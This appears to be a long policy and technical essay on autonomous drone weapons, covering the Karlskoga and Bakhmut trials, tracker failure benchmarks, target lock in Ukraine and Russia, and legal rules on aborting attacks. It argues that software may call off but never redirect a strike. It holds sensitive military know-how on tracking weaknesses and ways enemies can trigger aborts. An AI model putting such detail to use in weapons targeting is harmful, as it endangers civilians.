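A commander may set the condition that a strike can go ahead only if no civilians are close to the target. This condition prevents the harm that matters most to many people outside the armed forces, but machines can check it least well because the software has to establish that civilians are absent.

Suppose, again with invented figures, there is an even chance that one person is within 100 metres of a target in a town. The software spots 95 percent of the people its camera can see, but buildings and trees hide half of the places where somebody might be. It will therefore find a person who is there slightly less than half the time. If it finds nobody, and it never raises false alarms, the chance that somebody is there falls only from 50 to 34 percent. In an open field with nowhere to hide, the chance would fall to about 5 percent. Better software would make little difference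 in the town. Even a perfect detector would leave a 33 percent chance, because it could not find people hidden by buildings and trees.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia exploded near civilians who were sheltering. People take shelter when they hear a drone, so its camera may not detect them. A rule that depends on seeing people might therefore work worst where civilians have learned to take shelter during an attack.

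Detecting a person is a good reason to stop an attack, but failing to detect one is weak evidence that the area is empty. Commanders can sometimes protect people better with limits that are easier to measure, such as time. If workers leave a depot at six in the evening and return at seven in the morning, limiting the attack to between midnight and four in the morning will probably protect them better than a camera would, though someone still has to find out whether a night watchman works there.

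Other conditions are easier. A weapon can measure its own remaining fuel and detect that it has lost its lock or its link.

### Karlskoga and Bakhmut

Two trials that became public in 2026 show how much can depend on the area people set for a weapon. In both, software picked what to attack, and the area was the main limit people had set.

The first took place in January 2026 on a snow-covered test range at Karlskoga in Sweden. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) describes how a small drone from BAE Systems, running software from Scaleout, detected several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. The drone flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. People had set the mission's parameters and pressed the button to start it. A pilot stood by with a working link throughout but did not intervene.

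*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone relied on a human-drawn map. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* says that onboard software distinguished between types of target and chose among them based on the mission's requirements. Scaleout's technical description of its work at Karlskoga lists a missile-launching vehicle and a command vehicle among the target types.

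People chose the place and the order of priority, and the software chose the vehicle. If it had ranked the objects wrongly, it would presumably have destroyed a different piece of test equipment, which makes Karlskoga a good place to try such software. The test showed that a small drone can detect, rank and attack targets without help from the ground. It provided little evidence of what the drone would do on a road with a snowplough and a school bus, or how dangerous its mistakes would be there.

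The Ukrainian trial happened about two years before Castellanos-Jankiewicz described it in November 2026. Ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two combatants. Castellanos-Jankiewicz believes this was probably the first time autonomous drones killed people. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", he said, referring to everything in the selected area.

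A manufacturer has an interest in making its drones sound deadly, so "everything" may be an exaggeration. The number of dead doesn't show that the drones were accurate, because Castellanos-Jankiewicz's article does not describe what each of the ten drones hit. Such attacks were also unusual, since Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

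If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, though, the choice of field was nearly the only protection anyone had. The organisers at Karlskoga could decide what stood on the range and keep people away, while the Ukrainians near Bakhmut could only believe that everyone in the field was an enemy soldier. They may well have been right, since few civilians had any reason to be on that part of the front. But a medic treating the wounded or a soldier surrendering would have been in the same field, and the law protects both.

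### Why a tight area does not select a target

Deveraux would object that people were in control at Bakhmut too. In the monograph, Deveraux argues that humans always control such weapons because they design them, assign their missions, and decide when and where to use them. On this view, the debate pays too much attention to the last moments before a strike.

This is right about responsibility, since whoever marks the area and launches the drones should answer for what they hit and cannot blame the software. Whether it is also right about control depends on how well that person knows what is in the area. An officer who marks a field from an hour-old report has chosen a place, but chance will determine who is there. Mines work in much the same way, and Deveraux uses them as a precedent for letting a weapon act without supervision.

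The GGE on LAWS does not treat setting a target's parameters as selecting the target, and the margin example supports this distinction. The usable square in that example covers more than 60 football pitches. If other trucks are scattered at random, with an average of one per square kilometre, there is a 38 percent chance that the square contains at least one of them. A weapon looking for "a truck" could hit that one without breaking any limit.

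Shrinking the area reduces the expected number of lookalikes in proportion, but the margin limits how small the area can be. The weapon in the example cannot work in a square less than 310 metres across. If two identical tanks are parked 20 metres apart, and only one has a crew that has abandoned it and is surrendering beside it, this weapon cannot be confined to a square that separates them. Precise coordinates can single out a fixed target such as a bunker, but then the coordinates are a target record and a person has selected the bunker.

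People selected the targets in a demonstration in Florida in January 2026. According to a company release in Defense and Munitions, one operator assigned objectives to a group of drones and authorised lethal force against three targets. Software then flew the drones, kept them out of each other's way and guided them to impact. A hit on a fourth object nearby would clearly have been a failure. Near Bakhmut, nobody had named the targets beforehand, so a hit on almost anything in the field could count as a success.

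## Checking that the weapon is still following the same object

After a pilot marks a truck on a video screen, the guidance system has to find that truck again in every new picture, perhaps 30 times a second, until impact. If the software picks the truck behind it instead, the weapon will hit something nobody chose. Checking a signature or a map boundary can't detect this mistake, because the target record is still intact and the weapon may still be within every limit of place and time.

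### How a tracker keeps hold of an object

A tracker is software that follows an object through a video, starting from one picture in which somebody has marked the object. In each new picture, it scores possible matches by how closely they resemble the object in earlier pictures and how near they are to where its motion suggests it should be. It then follows the match with the highest score. There is nearly always a highest score, even when the object is hidden, such as a truck behind a barn, so a tracker that cannot report "not visible" will follow something else.

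On an empty road, the target's appearance and its predicted position match the same object. Smoke or a tree can hide the target, and the predicted position becomes less reliable the longer it stays hidden, because the driver may brake or turn. If a lorry that was side-on to the camera turns and shows its tailgate, another lorry that is still side-on may match the earlier pictures better. If the two vehicles look alike, the system can tell them apart only by position, which fails when one overtakes the other.

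*Rethinking Generic Object Tracking Toward Human-Level Perceptual Intelligence* (2026) lists much the same failures for its own tracker, though its examples are bees in flight and ducklings jumping on stairs rather than lorries. The tracker also struggled with targets that covered few pixels, and it tried to follow the wrong object when something hid the target.

Many trackers compare each new picture with recent ones they have stored, so one wrong choice can make the next more likely, as in the example of the tank that passed behind a tree. *SENTRY* (Alansari, Michael and colleagues, 2026) studied trackers built on SAM 2, Meta's general-purpose model for outlining objects in video. It concluded that they drifted mainly because they took the outline with the highest confidence without checking whether it fitted the object's recent movement. A confidence figure on the pilot's screen is therefore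 poor evidence that the weapon is still following the same object.

The candidates that a tracker rejects are better evidence. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič, 2025) reports that SAM 2 proposes three outlines for each picture, and that shortly before it jumped to a lookalike, one of the two outlines it rejected already contained that lookalike. A reviewer can ask whether a weapon's software records these rejected candidates, because a close rival gives warning while the weapon is still following the right object.

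### Failure rates in public tests

Developers of guided weapons don't usually publish how often their trackers jump to a different object. The closest public figures come from benchmarks, which are collections of ordinary videos where people have marked the right object by hand.

Videnović and colleagues built a test set specifically for lookalikes. They searched 808 test videos and kept 180 that were full of things resembling the target. The videos average 1,500 pictures, or about 50 seconds at 30 pictures a second. Three trackers from 2021 followed the target in 68, 75 and 85 percent of the pictures. SAM 2.1 followed it in 88.7 percent, and a version that Videnović and colleagues modified to handle lookalikes did so in 94.4 percent. In 2026 Alansari and colleagues reached 95.6 percent.

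That is fast progress, but the figure is hard to apply to a weapon. A loss of 4.4 percent could mean that the tracker lost the object for about two seconds in every video and then found it again, or that it followed the wrong thing throughout eight of the 180 videos and made no mistakes in the rest. Following the wrong truck for two seconds does no harm early in a weapon's flight, but at the end it means the weapon hits that truck. A buyer needs to know how many runs ended on the wrong object, which an average over pictures doesn't show.

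Trackers do much worse when the object disappears and comes back. For *MOSEv2*, Ding, Ying and colleagues (2025) collected 5,024 difficult videos, with an average of 13.6 lookalikes per target in the first frame. About half of the targets vanish and later return. The scores measure how closely the software's outline of the target matches the true one. SAM 2 scored 76.4 percent on the previous edition of the test and 50.9 percent on this one. Ding and colleagues also calculate separate scores for the stretches when the target is out of sight and for those after it returns. The methods they compared in the main test scored between 7.8 and 34.9 percent after the target's return.

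A contest in 2026 used a different set of videos from the same collection. The winning system, described in *VOS-Agent* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), scored 69.82 percent overall but only 34.87 percent after the target had returned. The next two teams scored 26.88 and 27.53 percent on that part. Inaccurate outlines also lower the score, so the winning software may have found the right object more than 35 percent of the time. If its outlines scored 70 percent whenever it had the right object, it had the right object about half the time.

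The winning team's software scored 79.12 while the target was out of sight. Any outline drawn then is wrong, so the software was marking something else about a fifth of that time. The second-placed team's software scored slightly better, at 81.57, but was worse at finding the object again. Reporting no target is safer than reporting the wrong truck, so someone buying a weapon might well prefer the second team's software, even though the contest ranked it lower on overall score.

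Results for vehicles filmed from drones are less extensive but more relevant here. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) describes software that gives each vehicle a number and is meant to keep that number on the same vehicle. Four vehicles kept their numbers after passing behind a tree, a van, a traffic-light board and a toll-station roof. Another was out of sight for 50 video frames and got a new number when it reappeared. In one video of three vehicles going under a bridge, two trackers kept all three numbers and three trackers changed all of them. These few examples were chosen to illustrate a method, so they don't show how often trackers keep the right number.

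If the software mistakes a returning vehicle for a new one and gives it a new number, that is also the safer error. The weapon would lose its target, whereas it would attack the wrong vehicle if the software gave the old number to a different one.

Drones also carry much smaller computers than these tests use. Alansari and colleagues timed their tracker on an A100, a processor made for data centres, where it handled about 33 pictures a second. The contest winners used a language model with 397 billion parameters to help tell lookalikes apart. Even so, in one example, every tracker that Alansari and colleagues tried permanently lost a tiny target after it had been out of view for about 100 pictures, or just over three seconds at 30 pictures a second.

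### Four seconds out of sight

A reviewer can work out how much a gap in tracking matters without knowing anything about the tracker. Suppose a vehicle can travel at up to 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour) and goes out of sight for four seconds. It may then be anywhere within 60 metres of where it vanished, a circle of about 11,310 square metres.

Suppose also that there are two lookalikes per hectare, spread at random. The circle then contains 2.26 of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is e^(−2.26), or about 10 percent. After a gap of one second, the radius is only 15 metres, and the chance that the circle contains none rises to about 87 percent.

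If a lookalike is in the circle, the tracker may still pick the right vehicle. If it could not tell the vehicles apart and chose at random among the target and any lookalikes in the circle, it would pick the target 93 percent of the time after one second and about 40 percent after four seconds.

For a top speed *v*, a gap *t* and a density of lookalikes *ρ*, the chance of an empty circle is e^(−πρv²t²). A reviewer can turn this round and ask how long the gap may last before the chance falls below some chosen figure, such as 95 percent:

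| Lookalikes per hectare | No lookalike after 1 s | No lookalike after 4 s | Longest gap that keeps the chance at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (two per square kilometre) | 99.9% | 98% | 6.0 s |
| 0.2 | 99% | 80% | 1.9 s |
| 2 | 87% | 10% | 0.6 s |
| 20 | 24% | almost 0% | 0.2 s |

A fixed rule, such as ending the lock after two seconds out of sight, would be needlessly strict in open country and much too loose in a car park. The permitted gap has to shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the density of similar objects, so a place with a hundred times as many lookalikes in the same area allows a tenth of the time. Once the object has been out of sight for longer than that, the weapon no longer has a target that a person selected, and it should not choose a replacement.

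The rule should use the density of objects that the sensor confuses with the target, which may be far more numerous than vehicles of the same model. Most trucks look alike to a cheap camera at a distance. Either someone has to estimate this density before launch, or the weapon has to count similar objects during the flight. Counting them in flight depends on the same recognition software that the rule is supposed to check.

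Vehicles are rarely spread at random. In a convoy with 50 metres between trucks, a circle with a 60-metre radius around one truck always includes the next, however empty the surrounding fields are. A reviewer should treat a convoy as crowded unless the commander has selected all of it. But a truck that enters a tunnel can come out only at the ends, so the circle includes places the truck can't be, and a developer could reasonably ask for a longer gap in tracking to be allowed there.

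Even if the circle is empty, the next vehicle to appear may not be the target. The target may have stopped behind the barn while another vehicle that was already parked there drives out. The software would then find the wrong vehicle as its only candidate, at the place and time predicted for the target.

### Target lock in Ukraine and Russia

Software guidance on small Ukrainian attack drones is usually what the trade calls last-mile targeting. The pilot clicks on an object on the screen, and the drone keeps flying towards it if jamming cuts the connection. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes the technique and compares it to the focus tracking in a decent camera. It has become common, and according to Kakissis, dozens of Ukrainian units use a drone with such guidance from one company, The Fourth Law. 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати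 зв'язку* (2026) reports that a second drone with the company's module received official approval in July.

A Ukrainian deputy minister said in 2024 that the operator typically selects the target from 500 to 1,000 metres away (Savage, *Ukraine conflict*, Janes). Russian battlefield jammers tend to take effect at about that distance. If we assume a plausible speed of 30 metres a second, the drone covers that distance in 17 to 33 seconds. If the link fails soon after the operator selects the target, the software has to keep tracking the same object for nearly all that time with nobody watching.

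Some pilots describe longer distances. Mex, the pilot who recalled the strike at 20 kilometres, told Reuters that the guidance system had learned to recognise motorcycles, cars and so on. If Mex sets a mark from two or three kilometres out, "it will already adjust to" the car. By a rough calculation, a car five metres long covers about six pixels at 500 metres and only one at 2.5 kilometres on a camera with a 90-degree view and an image 1,280 pixels wide. This suggests that, unless the camera has a strong zoom, the pilot marks a spot and the software moves the mark to a car when the weapon gets close enough for the software to recognise one.

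If only one car is there, the result is the same as if the pilot had clicked on it. If there are two, the software chooses between them, and it can't check that its choice is the same object because it has no earlier picture of the right car to compare it with.

The software may also detect an object before the pilot can see it. A soldier in Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* praises it for spotting a target from a kilometre away and drawing a box around it, when the pilot may not see the target at all. A pilot who accepts that box has selected a particular object, but is relying on the software to have identified it correctly. A reviewer should check that the pilot can enlarge the picture or wait before confirming.

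Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* describes a different method for longer-range Ukrainian drones, citing the defence ministry. An operator flies the drone to a designated map square, where the software recognises a target and puts the tracking marker on it. Perfect tracking would show only that the drone hit the object the software had picked.

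When the link drops, a drone may hold its last course or follow a target it has locked onto, and the two look alike on film. TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability*, an early and sceptical look at two Ukrainian videos, pointed out that an autopilot might have just held the drone's last course. That is enough to hit a parked tank, and neither target in the videos was moving. Against a truck driving across the drone's path at 15 metres a second, holding the course for five seconds would miss by up to 75 metres. Following the truck requires a lock on it, which brings the risk that the lock will jump to another truck, so a buyer should find out whether the drone locks onto its target or only holds its course.

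Russia uses target lock too. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that Russian operators still have to determine the target, but the drones are increasingly able to pursue it from there. The Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) describes Russian drones and missiles that lock on automatically and keep going after they lose contact with the operator. It adds that Ukrainian intelligence has reported some that search for and choose targets themselves. Both accounts come from outside Russia's forces, and Molfar is Ukrainian. There is little public evidence of how often Russian locks fail, apart from single cases such as a Lancet drone that veered into a pile of debris in 2024.

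### What developers say about error

A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard who goes by Jack told Euromaidan Press that a successful lock often depends on how many pixels the target covers, and that reliability drops quickly when it covers only a few. This is consistent with the benchmarks. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that in battlefield tests, drones with AI regularly failed to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see. The officer had no product to sell, so the remark deserves some weight, although it concerns finding targets rather than tracking them.

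Merlin Hipp, who founded the German company Lancelot Systems, said that its model identifies Russian targets with "over 80% certainty". Hipp's screen showed a percentage above each vehicle, with lower percentages for vehicles further away. These percentages are the software's own confidence scores. The article doesn't mention anyone checking whether about eight in ten of the objects marked 80 percent were what the software reported, so the scores may not match how often the software is right.

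Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that the company's products had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 20 to 80 percent in preliminary results from one brigade. Azhnyuk said one of the biggest changes was that the software now recognises a target as it passes through shadows or tree lines, where older software locked on to a set of pixels and lost it.

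This is an improvement, but it may change the kind of mistake the drone makes. Software that follows a patch of pixels and loses a truck in the shade often starts following the shade instead. Software that recognises trucks will look for a truck when the shade ends, and may switch to a different one if it is closer. The hit rate would rise whether the drone hit the chosen truck or another one. Whether it hits the chosen truck more often depends on how well the software can tell trucks apart, and Kateryna Bondar of CSIS doubts that it can make fine distinctions. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian software, trained mostly on footage from cheap analogue cameras, can tell a tank from a person but not a soldier from a civilian.

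In a demonstration in western Ukraine, a reconnaissance drone photographed a civilian car from every angle and passed the pictures to a small attack drone called the D4. Rain blurred the D4's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but it eventually found the car without help from its operators. A moving car could have travelled 18 kilometres in that time, so the D4 can't have kept useful track of it. It found a car that matched the pictures. That is enough on a training field with one such car, but on a street the D4 might find a different car of the same model and colour.

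### Whether a lock beats a jammed pilot

The strongest argument for target lock is that the alternative is often worse. Without target lock, when jamming blinds the pilot, the drone flies on and comes down with its explosive in a place nobody selected.

Azhnyuk's figures show how strong the argument could be. Without the lock, at a hit rate of 20 percent, 80 hits take 400 drones, and 320 go astray. With it, at 80 percent, 80 hits take 100 drones, and 20 go astray. Even if all 20 hit some other vehicle, the unassisted drones would do as much harm by hitting the wrong thing with one in 16 of their 320 strays, which is quite possible near a village.

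But the comparison depends heavily on the starting hit rate. The Ukrainian official who spoke to Reuters in 2024 put it at 30 to 50 percent for most units. At 50 percent, 80 hits leave only 80 strays, and one in four of those would have to hit something for the two methods to be equally harmful. Drones that lose their pilots over open fields probably hit something less often than that.

The 20 and 80 percent figures also come from a seller describing one brigade's early results. The article doesn't say whether the same pilots flew against similar targets under similar jamming before and after, or what counted as a hit. If the brigade counted a strike on any Russian vehicle, it would have recorded a success even when a drone switched from one truck to another. Azhnyuk also told Kakissis that superior capabilities can make one side "10,000 times more effective", but he wasn't reporting a measurement.

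Nobody in these accounts reports what share of locked drones hit the object the pilot had marked, which is the figure that would settle the matter. It is hard to collect because the pilot's video ends when the link does. Collecting it would take a second drone to film each attack, or a recording that survives the explosion. Units also tend to publish the videos in which something blows up.

Other researchers can repeat the benchmark tests, but the benchmarks contain many fish, footballs and pedestrians and few armoured vehicles seen through an analogue camera. A tracker trained on trucks might follow trucks better than these scores suggest. But a module that costs about $70, such as The Fourth Law's, might do worse than software running on a data-centre processor.

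For a buyer, the better comparison may be with a pilot using a fibre-optic cable rather than a jammed one. Within the cable's reach, the pilot can watch the target until impact and correct the lock if it jumps to another object. The case for target lock is strongest beyond that reach, where the pilot would otherwise lose control, and against a vehicle standing alone in open country, where the software has little else to follow. In a town, with 20 lookalikes per hectare, a passing bus can hide the target for longer than the fifth of a second in the table.

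## Letting the software call off an attack but not redirect it

If a passing bus hides the chosen truck for too long, the weapon is still flying but no longer has a target that a person selected. A simple rule for this situation, and for the rest of the flight, is that the software may narrow what a person approved but never widen it. It may cancel an attack before it starts or stop one under way, but it may not choose another truck, extend the deadline or enlarge the permitted area.

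The person approves a set of strikes, *A*, where each strike is a combination of an object, a place and a time. The set still open to the weapon, *B*, equals *A* at launch and may only shrink after that. If *B* becomes empty, the weapon aborts. *B* stays inside *A* however often the software narrows the attack, so a reviewer doesn't have to predict the order of the software's decisions. Limiting the size of each change does not guarantee this, because ten shifts of 20 metres can move an aim point by 200 metres.

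The Geneva clause on mission parameters limits the size of changes. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the chair replaced "substantially" with "material" because the old term was ambiguous. It is hardly clearer under the new term whether a change of 20 metres counts. Read literally, such a clause could also stop software from bringing its own deadline forward, which endangers nobody near the target. It is usually easier to check whether a change narrows or widens the attack than whether it is material.

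An abort also has to be final unless a person reverses it. If the software could restore an attack that an operator had cancelled, a single fault could undo the cancellation. A brief pause, such as waiting a second for a tank to emerge from behind a tree, does not count as an abort.

### The argument for the rule

1. A person has judged that an attack on a particular target, within particular limits, is lawful and worthwhile.
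2. That judgment covers nothing else. Approving a strike on one truck does not approve a strike on the truck behind it.
3. If the software stops the attack, nobody suffers a strike that no person approved. If it redirects the weapon, somebody may.
4. People can usually order a second attack, but they cannot undo a wrong one.

Therefore, the software may stop the attack, but only a person may choose a new target.

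The person's judgment can be wrong, as the air controller's was in Afghanistan in 2001. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a mistake made with better information. In August 2009, Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in the Afghan mountains. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

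Ramos concludes that people must keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, but adds that software flagging contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome. The rule allows such software. Software with data on the other Rangers' positions could have blocked the shot without having to find the real enemy. Software with only the intercepts and the snipers' reports would probably have made the same judgment as Ramos.

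The argument rests mainly on the second premise, which would hold even if software were as accurate as people. However accurate a drone is, nobody has approved an attack on a truck that nobody considered. If the second truck might be the more important target, the commander can approve both trucks before launch, with an instruction to hit the second if the first has gone.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) develops this idea into an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients set out what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Commanders would first work through a weapon's possible actions in simulation, slowing down fast decisions and speeding up slow ones, and then authorise actions in advance, without the pressure of the moment. If they plan well, the only targets the attacker gives up under the rule are those that nobody foresaw. The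 medical comparison also supports treating stopping and redirecting differently, because in England a legally binding advance decision can refuse a treatment but cannot demand one.

The other two premises are weaker, because a weapon can still hurt people where it lands after its attack is called off, and sometimes there is no time for a second attack.

### After the target or the link is lost

If the link fails but the weapon is still following the chosen truck, the approval still covers the strike. The rule lets the weapon continue, although nobody can now call it off. If the weapon has lost the truck, the designer has several options:

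| Choice | Risk for civilians | Risk for the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Search again | The weapon finds a similar vehicle and hits it | The search uses up fuel and time |
| Continue to the last known point | The weapon hits whoever is there now | A moving target has probably left |
| Ask the operator | A hurried operator approves the wrong object | Jamming blocks the question, or the target escapes during the delay |
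| Divert to a safe place | People may have arrived there since somebody checked it | The weapon is usually lost, and it may lack the fuel or height to get there |
| Disarm and come down | The falling weapon hits somebody, or leaves explosive on the ground | The weapon is lost, and the enemy may recover it |
| Self-destruct in the air | Fragments and burning debris fall over a wider area | The weapon is lost, but the enemy learns less from the remains |

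Searching again fits the rule only while there is good reason to think the truck the software finds will be the same one. That may be true for six seconds in open country and a fraction of a second in a car park. After that, the weapon is searching for any truck that resembles the first.

If a weapon loses track of its target, continuing to the last known point is fine for a bunker, because a bunker doesn't move. If the target is a moving truck, exploding there goes beyond what the person approved, which was a strike on the truck and not on that stretch of road.

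Asking the operator keeps the choice with a person, if there is time to make it. Devitt describes the Ocius Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat that sails by itself but switches to remote operation to avoid collisions. A slow boat can wait for an answer, but a small attack drone may have only 17 seconds left, including the time the operator needs to understand the picture. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation's warning that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little judgment. The question should therefore come with a fresh picture of the object, and the weapon should treat silence as a refusal.

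For a drone over open country, a sensible order is to look briefly for the same object, then consult the operator if the link works, then divert to ground that somebody has already checked. If the drone can't get there, whether it should disarm or self-destruct depends on what is below it.

### The American rules on lost links and ending attacks

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive applied the rule against widening to lost communications links. It required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, it would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

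The 2023 version has no such sentence. Instead, the Department of Defense relies on its senior review, which a drone built to pick a new target when jammed would have to go through. Neither version bans that drone outright, since senior officials could also approve weapons outside the exempt categories under the 2012 version. But the old sentence gave engineers a rule for what had to happen when the link failed, while the new wording depends on what the weapon's makers intend. A buyer can copy the old sentence into the contract.

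The newer version is stricter about ending attacks. The 2012 version required a weapon to stop or consult an operator only if it could not finish within the intended time. The 2023 version adds the intended area and other constraints. It also replaces the requirement to "seek" further input before continuing with one to "obtain" it. Under the old wording, a developer could argue that a drone that had asked and received no answer had complied, but the new wording requires an answer. The revision that President Trump ordered in June should keep the word "obtain".

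A drone that loses its link does not have to call off the attack for that reason alone. It can finish the attack with nobody watching if it is still following the selected tank, inside its permitted area and before its deadline.

Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as an operator overriding a machine, from control through design. They read the 2012 directive's requirement that a weapon stop or ask the operator as direct control, which goes beyond the directive's general emphasis on design. That reading is right when the operator can answer, but if the link is dead, people control the weapon only through what they built and loaded beforehand.

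The directive also requires clear procedures for operators to deactivate a weapon's functions, and its principles for AI call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A supervised autonomous weapon must let its operators end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If the weapon is far away, operators need a working link to it to do any of this.

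### The UN clause on deactivation

Under the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, states should ensure that people can deactivate an autonomous weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "and/or" weakens this considerably. A drone that an operator can switch off by radio would comply even if it could not stop by itself, and a jammer would then remove the only safeguard. A buyer should ask for both capabilities in any weapon that might lose its link.

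Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a provision in the text on the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. Its later list of deletions from the adopted report does not include this provision, so it probably survived in some form. The exact wording is in the final report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

It may also be unclear what operators have to deactivate. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, notes that the adopted definition covers weapons and components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required functional integration. Sari argues that this could include a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, a program elsewhere validates it, and whichever weapon is available attacks it. Switching off one drone in this network may only cause the software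 to send another. Operators therefore have to cancel the attack on the target itself, and the cancellation has to reach every weapon that could be assigned to that target.

### How an approval ages

A person approves an attack based on what they know at the time. Afterwards, a family may walk up to a targeted tank, its crew may surrender, or a targeted army lorry may start carrying civilians out of a village. The stored target can still be correct even though the reasons for attacking it no longer apply.

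As a rough model, suppose civilians come dangerously close to a target by a village road three times an hour on average, crews surrender or become unable to fight 0.5 times an hour, and vehicles change use 0.1 times an hour, for a total of 3.6 relevant changes an hour. If these changes happen independently, the chance that none has happened after *t* hours is e^(−3.6*t*). That is 97 percent after 30 seconds, 55 percent after ten minutes and 3 percent after an hour. The approval's half-life, the time it takes for this chance to fall to 50 percent, is just under 12 minutes. In a field with no civilians, it would be about 70 minutes.

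The assumption that changes happen independently of the attack matters more than the invented rates. Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones, and they may raise their hands because one is approaching. The approval can therefore stop being valid in the last few seconds, when a jammed drone is flying by itself.

Software can stop an attack only in response to changes it can detect. It may recognise people walking up to a tank, and perhaps raised hands if the camera is good enough, but it usually can't tell that a lorry is now being used for something else. Because of changes like that, the approval needs an expiry time. Only a person should be able to extend it, because software that renewed its own approval would be extending the attack beyond what a person had approved.

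*Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that users stationed beside a weapon can see when the surroundings have changed and then adapt the weapon or switch it off. The crew of a ship's defensive gun can do this, but the operators of a drone that has flown for an hour can do so only if the link still works and somebody is watching.

### The duty to cancel an attack

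Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects victims of war, an attack that was lawful when ordered can become unlawful before it is carried out. Article 57 requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Article 41 separately forbids attacking people who have surrendered.

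Article 57 supports treating stopping and redirecting differently. New information can require an attacker to cancel an attack, but it never authorises a strike on something else. Before attacking a different object, the planners must do everything feasible to verify that it is a lawful target. If a drone switches from one truck to another by itself, nobody has tried to verify that the second truck is a lawful target.

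A developer could argue that if nobody is watching, nothing becomes "apparent" and the duty to cancel an attack never arises. This reading would reward armies for using weapons that nobody can supervise. But Article 57 also requires all feasible precautions in choosing the means of attack. A commander who has two suitable drones for a long flight over a town, and can recall only one of them, would struggle to justify using the other. The law does not require every weapon to be recallable, since nobody can recall an artillery shell. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, so circumstances have little time to change after the decision to fire.

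The software also cannot take over the duty. The GGE's December draft states that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". A drone that recognises an ambulance and stops is carrying out a precaution that people chose. If it records an ambulance and continues, the people who set it up have to explain why that information did not stop the attack.

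Some states, including the United States, have not joined the protocol. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye reminded the final day's meeting in September that it is not a party. The ICRC regards the duty to cancel an attack as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined.

### When stopping costs lives

Suppose a rocket launcher is about to fire on a town, and the drone sent to destroy it calls off the attack because its software misreads a shadow. The rockets may then kill people whom the attack could have saved.

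How serious this is depends on whether there is time to try again. Suppose that, without a check, 95 of 100 drones hit the chosen target and five hit something else. A check stops four of those five, but also stops one in ten of the correct attacks. On average, 85.5 drones then hit the chosen target and one hits something else. To get 95 correct hits, the unit has to launch 111 drones, which will make about 1.1 wrong hits. Using eleven extra drones to prevent about four wrong strikes is reasonable, provided the aborted ones come down harmlessly. But against the rocket launcher, the second drone may arrive too late.

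The software should therefore stop more readily in some attacks than in others. Let *p* be the chance that it is following the wrong object, *H* the harm of a wrong strike and *M* the harm of missing the right target. Stopping is better when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*M*, that is, when *p* > *M*/(*M* + *H*). If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed one, the weapon should stop once *p* passes 10 percent. An interceptor chasing a missile over empty sea should almost never stop, because *H* is close to zero. A person has to set this threshold before launch, and it should be part of the signed mission data. Trackers' confidence figures are poor estimates of *p*, so trials have to measure how often a tracker is wrong at a given figure.

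This objection shows that stopping is not always the safer choice. It does not justify letting the software redirect the weapon, because if a drone stops too easily, the solution is to raise the threshold for stopping.

### When the enemy causes the abort

An enemy who knows what makes a weapon call off an attack can create those conditions deliberately. Chaff can break a missile's lock, and soldiers can paint a red cross on an ammunition lorry or park it beside a real ambulance. Using a false red cross is illegal, but an enemy may do it anyway.

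The reply is that an enemy gains less by deceiving a weapon that can only call off its attack than by deceiving one that can redirect itself. The attacker loses a drone if it is tricked into stopping, but if the drone can redirect itself, the enemy may be able to choose what it hits, such as a school or an allied base. Senator Gallego's warning about accidents that an enemy causes on purpose applies mainly to weapons that can redirect themselves.

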